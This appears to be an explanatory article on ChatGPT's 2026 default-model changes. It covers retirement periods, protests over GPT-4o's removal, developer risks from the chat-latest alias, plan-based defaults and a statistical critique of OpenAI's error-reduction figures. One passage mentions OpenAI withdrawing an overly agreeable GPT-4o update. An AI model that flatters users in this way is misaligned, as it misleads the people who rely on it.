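GPT-5.3 Instant was the default for nine weeks, then stayed available to subscribers as an optional model for three months. That period ended around 5 August, a day before OpenAI announced the replacement for GPT-5.5 Instant, so a subscriber who disliked GPT-5.5 Instant could have avoided it almost entirely. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention a similar period of access to GPT-5.5 Instant.

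### The protests over GPT-4o

People watch these changes closely because of how OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and made it the default for every account, including free ones, as BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* reported. It removed GPT-4o from the model menu the same day, without warning. Many users complained that GPT-5 was colder, and some said they had lost a companion.

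Altman said the next day that Plus subscribers would be able to use GPT-4o again, and OpenAI returned it to the menu for paying users within a week. He also promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever removed it for good.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. People objected again, and some described the model's personality as emotionally important to them, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Makes GPT-5.5 Instant the Default ChatGPT Model*. This time OpenAI retired the model despite the objections.

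OpenAI has good reasons to retire old models, since each one takes up computing capacity and needs safeguards that OpenAI has to keep working. OpenAI also had to withdraw an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o in April 2025, so some of what people missed about that model may have been a manner that OpenAI thought was bad for them. But someone who has talked to a model every day for a year loses something when it disappears, even if its successor scores higher on every test. Three months' access to the old model doesn't prevent that loss, but it gives people time to try the new one before they have to depend on it.

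OpenAI also lets users adjust the tone of any model they use. By June 2026 they could choose a preset such as Friendly, Efficient or Candid, and set how warm or concise replies were and how often they included emojis. These settings apply to both existing and new chats. They can make a change of model less jarring, but they don't restore the old model.

### chat-latest and developers

Developers who build products on OpenAI's models send requests through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. Each request must name a model. The name "chat-latest" refers to ChatGPT's current Instant model, and OpenAI can switch it to a different model without developers having to change anything. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant under that name on 5 May, and the 28 May update also reached developers.

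This suits developers who want their product to answer as ChatGPT does, but it causes trouble for those who need the same behavior every day. For example, a clinic's software might ask the model to list the points a patient raised, then look for bullet points in the reply. OpenAI designed the 28 May update to make the model write fewer "bullet-heavy" answers. If the model switched to ordinary sentences, the software might find nothing to extract, even though the clinic hadn't changed its code.

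A change in tone can be harder to notice than a failure like this. A bank might have approved the wording of its assistant's replies in early May, and a month later the assistant could be chattier or leave out a warning. The new behavior might be better on average and still break a rule the bank has to follow.

Developers who need stable behavior are better off requesting a fixed version of a model, if OpenAI offers one. It stays the same until OpenAI retires it, but they miss improvements such as the May update's much better handling of sexual content. Developers who keep using chat-latest can regularly run a saved set of test requests, but small sets catch only large changes. If failures on 200 requests rose from 4 to 10, the increase could be due to chance.

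In its August announcement, OpenAI said the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol would be available only in ChatGPT's ordinary chats, because it had tuned the model for them. OpenAI did not mention chat-latest, so the future of chat-latest is unclear.

### The replacement of 6 August

OpenAI had released the GPT-5.6 models in July, but not as the default. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) describes three versions: Sol, the most capable, which was available only on paid plans above Go; Luna, the fastest; and Terra, which balanced speed and power. Free and Go users could use Terra only in ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for longer professional tasks and for programming. They still had GPT-5.5 Instant in ordinary chats.

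On 6 August OpenAI announced different replacements for different plans:

| | Free and Go | Plus and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| New default | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol, in a new version for everyday chats |
| Start | During the week of 6 August | 6 August |
| Control over reasoning | A Think button for harder questions | A slider |
| Text chats | Unlimited from the week of 10 August | No change announced |

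The "unlimited" chats still had safeguards against abuse, and OpenAI kept its limits on images, file uploads and other tools. Even so, the change was large for free users, whose allowance had previously varied with demand. Luna was the smallest of the GPT-5.6 models, according to Zahn, and its size probably helped make the change affordable.

In May everyone got the same default model, but from August people who paid more got a stronger one. Sol, for example, scored about 10 points higher than Luna on HealthBench Professional. Researchers testing "ChatGPT" since the August change therefore need to specify the plan as well as the date.

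The August release also ended the division between Instant and Thinking models for Plus and Pro users. Until then, an automatic switch to GPT-5.5 Thinking could change the tone of the answers. With GPT-5.6, Sol handles both quick answers and longer reasoning, so "Instant" became a setting rather than a separate model. OpenAI said it wanted a higher setting to feel like the same model taking more time.

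Work and Codex still used the July version of Sol, so two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at once. OpenAI distinguishes them by month in the system card.

### How much more accurate the replacements were

OpenAI found that on financial, medical and legal prompts, Luna's answers were about 62% less likely than GPT-5.5 Instant's to contain a factual error, and Sol's were 68% less likely.

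The system card gives rougher figures for all three of OpenAI's sets of prompts, which show a much wider gap between the two models.

| Set of prompts | Fall in errors with Luna | Fall in errors with Sol |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Over 60% | Roughly 60% |
| User-flagged | Roughly 30% | Roughly 60% |
| Factuality-heavy | Roughly 30% | Roughly 60% |

The factuality-heavy prompts are closest to ordinary use, so 30% is a better guide than 62% to what most free users gained. OpenAI calls Sol's improvements statistically significant but doesn't say this about Luna's. It also doesn't say whether the rougher figures refer to claims or to answers, which may be why the table gives "roughly 60%" for Sol on the high-stakes prompts while the announcement gives 68%.

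Shorter answers could explain a small part of the improvement. On HealthBench, Sol's answers were about 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. If 3.8% of claims are false and errors are independent, cutting an answer from 20 claims to 16 would lower the chance of at least one error from 54% to 46%, a relative fall of 14%. That is well short of the 68% improvement, so Sol must also have made fewer mistakes per claim, unless its answers to the high-stakes prompts were far shorter.

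It is also unclear which version of GPT-5.5 Instant was the baseline for the hallucination results. OpenAI's August health scores for the model seem to come from the launch version. If the hallucination results do too, they don't show how much accuracy changed for people who had been using the June update.

### Why the percentages cannot be multiplied

It is tempting to combine these results with the 52.5% fall that OpenAI announced in May. If GPT-5.5 Instant made 47.5% as many errors as GPT-5.3 Instant, and Sol made 32% as many as GPT-5.5 Instant, then Sol would seem to make about 15% as many as GPT-5.3 Instant:

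0.475 × 0.32 = 0.152

The 52.5% reduction is in false claims, while the 68% reduction is in answers with at least one false claim, so combining them into an 85% fall over five months mixes two units.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that 8% of GPT-5.3 Instant's claims were false, that every answer has 20 claims, and that errors are independent. Applying OpenAI's two percentages to the right units gives these rates:

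| | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 8% | 3.8% | 0.9% | 88% |
| Answers with an error | 81% | 54% | 17% | 79% |

Neither total is 85%. Both depend on the starting rate and the answer length, which OpenAI's text does not give for the high-stakes prompts.

Even with matching units, the May and August results might not be comparable, because the tests may have changed. OpenAI describes the three sets of prompts in the same way both times, but it warns that its datasets and graders change. If it had added prompts that GPT-5.5 Instant answered badly, the August comparison would favor the new models. A stricter grader could move the percentages in either direction. To measure the whole change from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI would have to test both models on the same prompts with the same grader.

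### The default models in December 2026

GPT-5.6 was the default for only about two months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September, at first only in Work and Codex for ChatGPT users, and charged developers half as much as for the GPT-5.6 versions, according to Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster*. In October it brought them to ordinary chats, starting to roll out GPT-6 Sol to paid plans other than Go on 7 October and GPT-6 Luna to Free and Go users the next day, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026).

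| Default from | Free and Go | Plus and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
| 6 August 2026, or later that week for Free and Go | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 7 October 2026, or 8 October for Free and Go | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still appear to be the defaults in early December. OpenAI has released newer models since, but not for ordinary chats. It added GPT-6.1 Terra to Work and Codex in October, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the November models as available in Work, Codex and the API. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still names GPT-5.6 Luna as the new default for Free and Go users, but that line is probably left over from August.

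The October release changed both the model and the form of its answers. Through a feature OpenAI calls Intelligent UI, ChatGPT can now reply with charts, forms and small tools, such as a calculator for splitting a restaurant bill. It can also begin to answer while it is still reasoning or searching, and add what it finds later. *GPT-6向所有用户开放，ChatGPT交互升级* (杨, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 at the Instant setting started answering questions that need a web search 44% sooner on average than GPT-5.6 did.

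A model that answers while it is still reasoning can start sooner, but it could also give its verdict too early, as GPT-5.5 Instant did in OpenAI's algebra example, unless OpenAI has trained it to check first.

The default is still weaker than the strongest model in the chat menu, GPT-6 Astra, which powers the Pro setting. OpenAI gives users on the standard Business plan 15 Pro messages a month.
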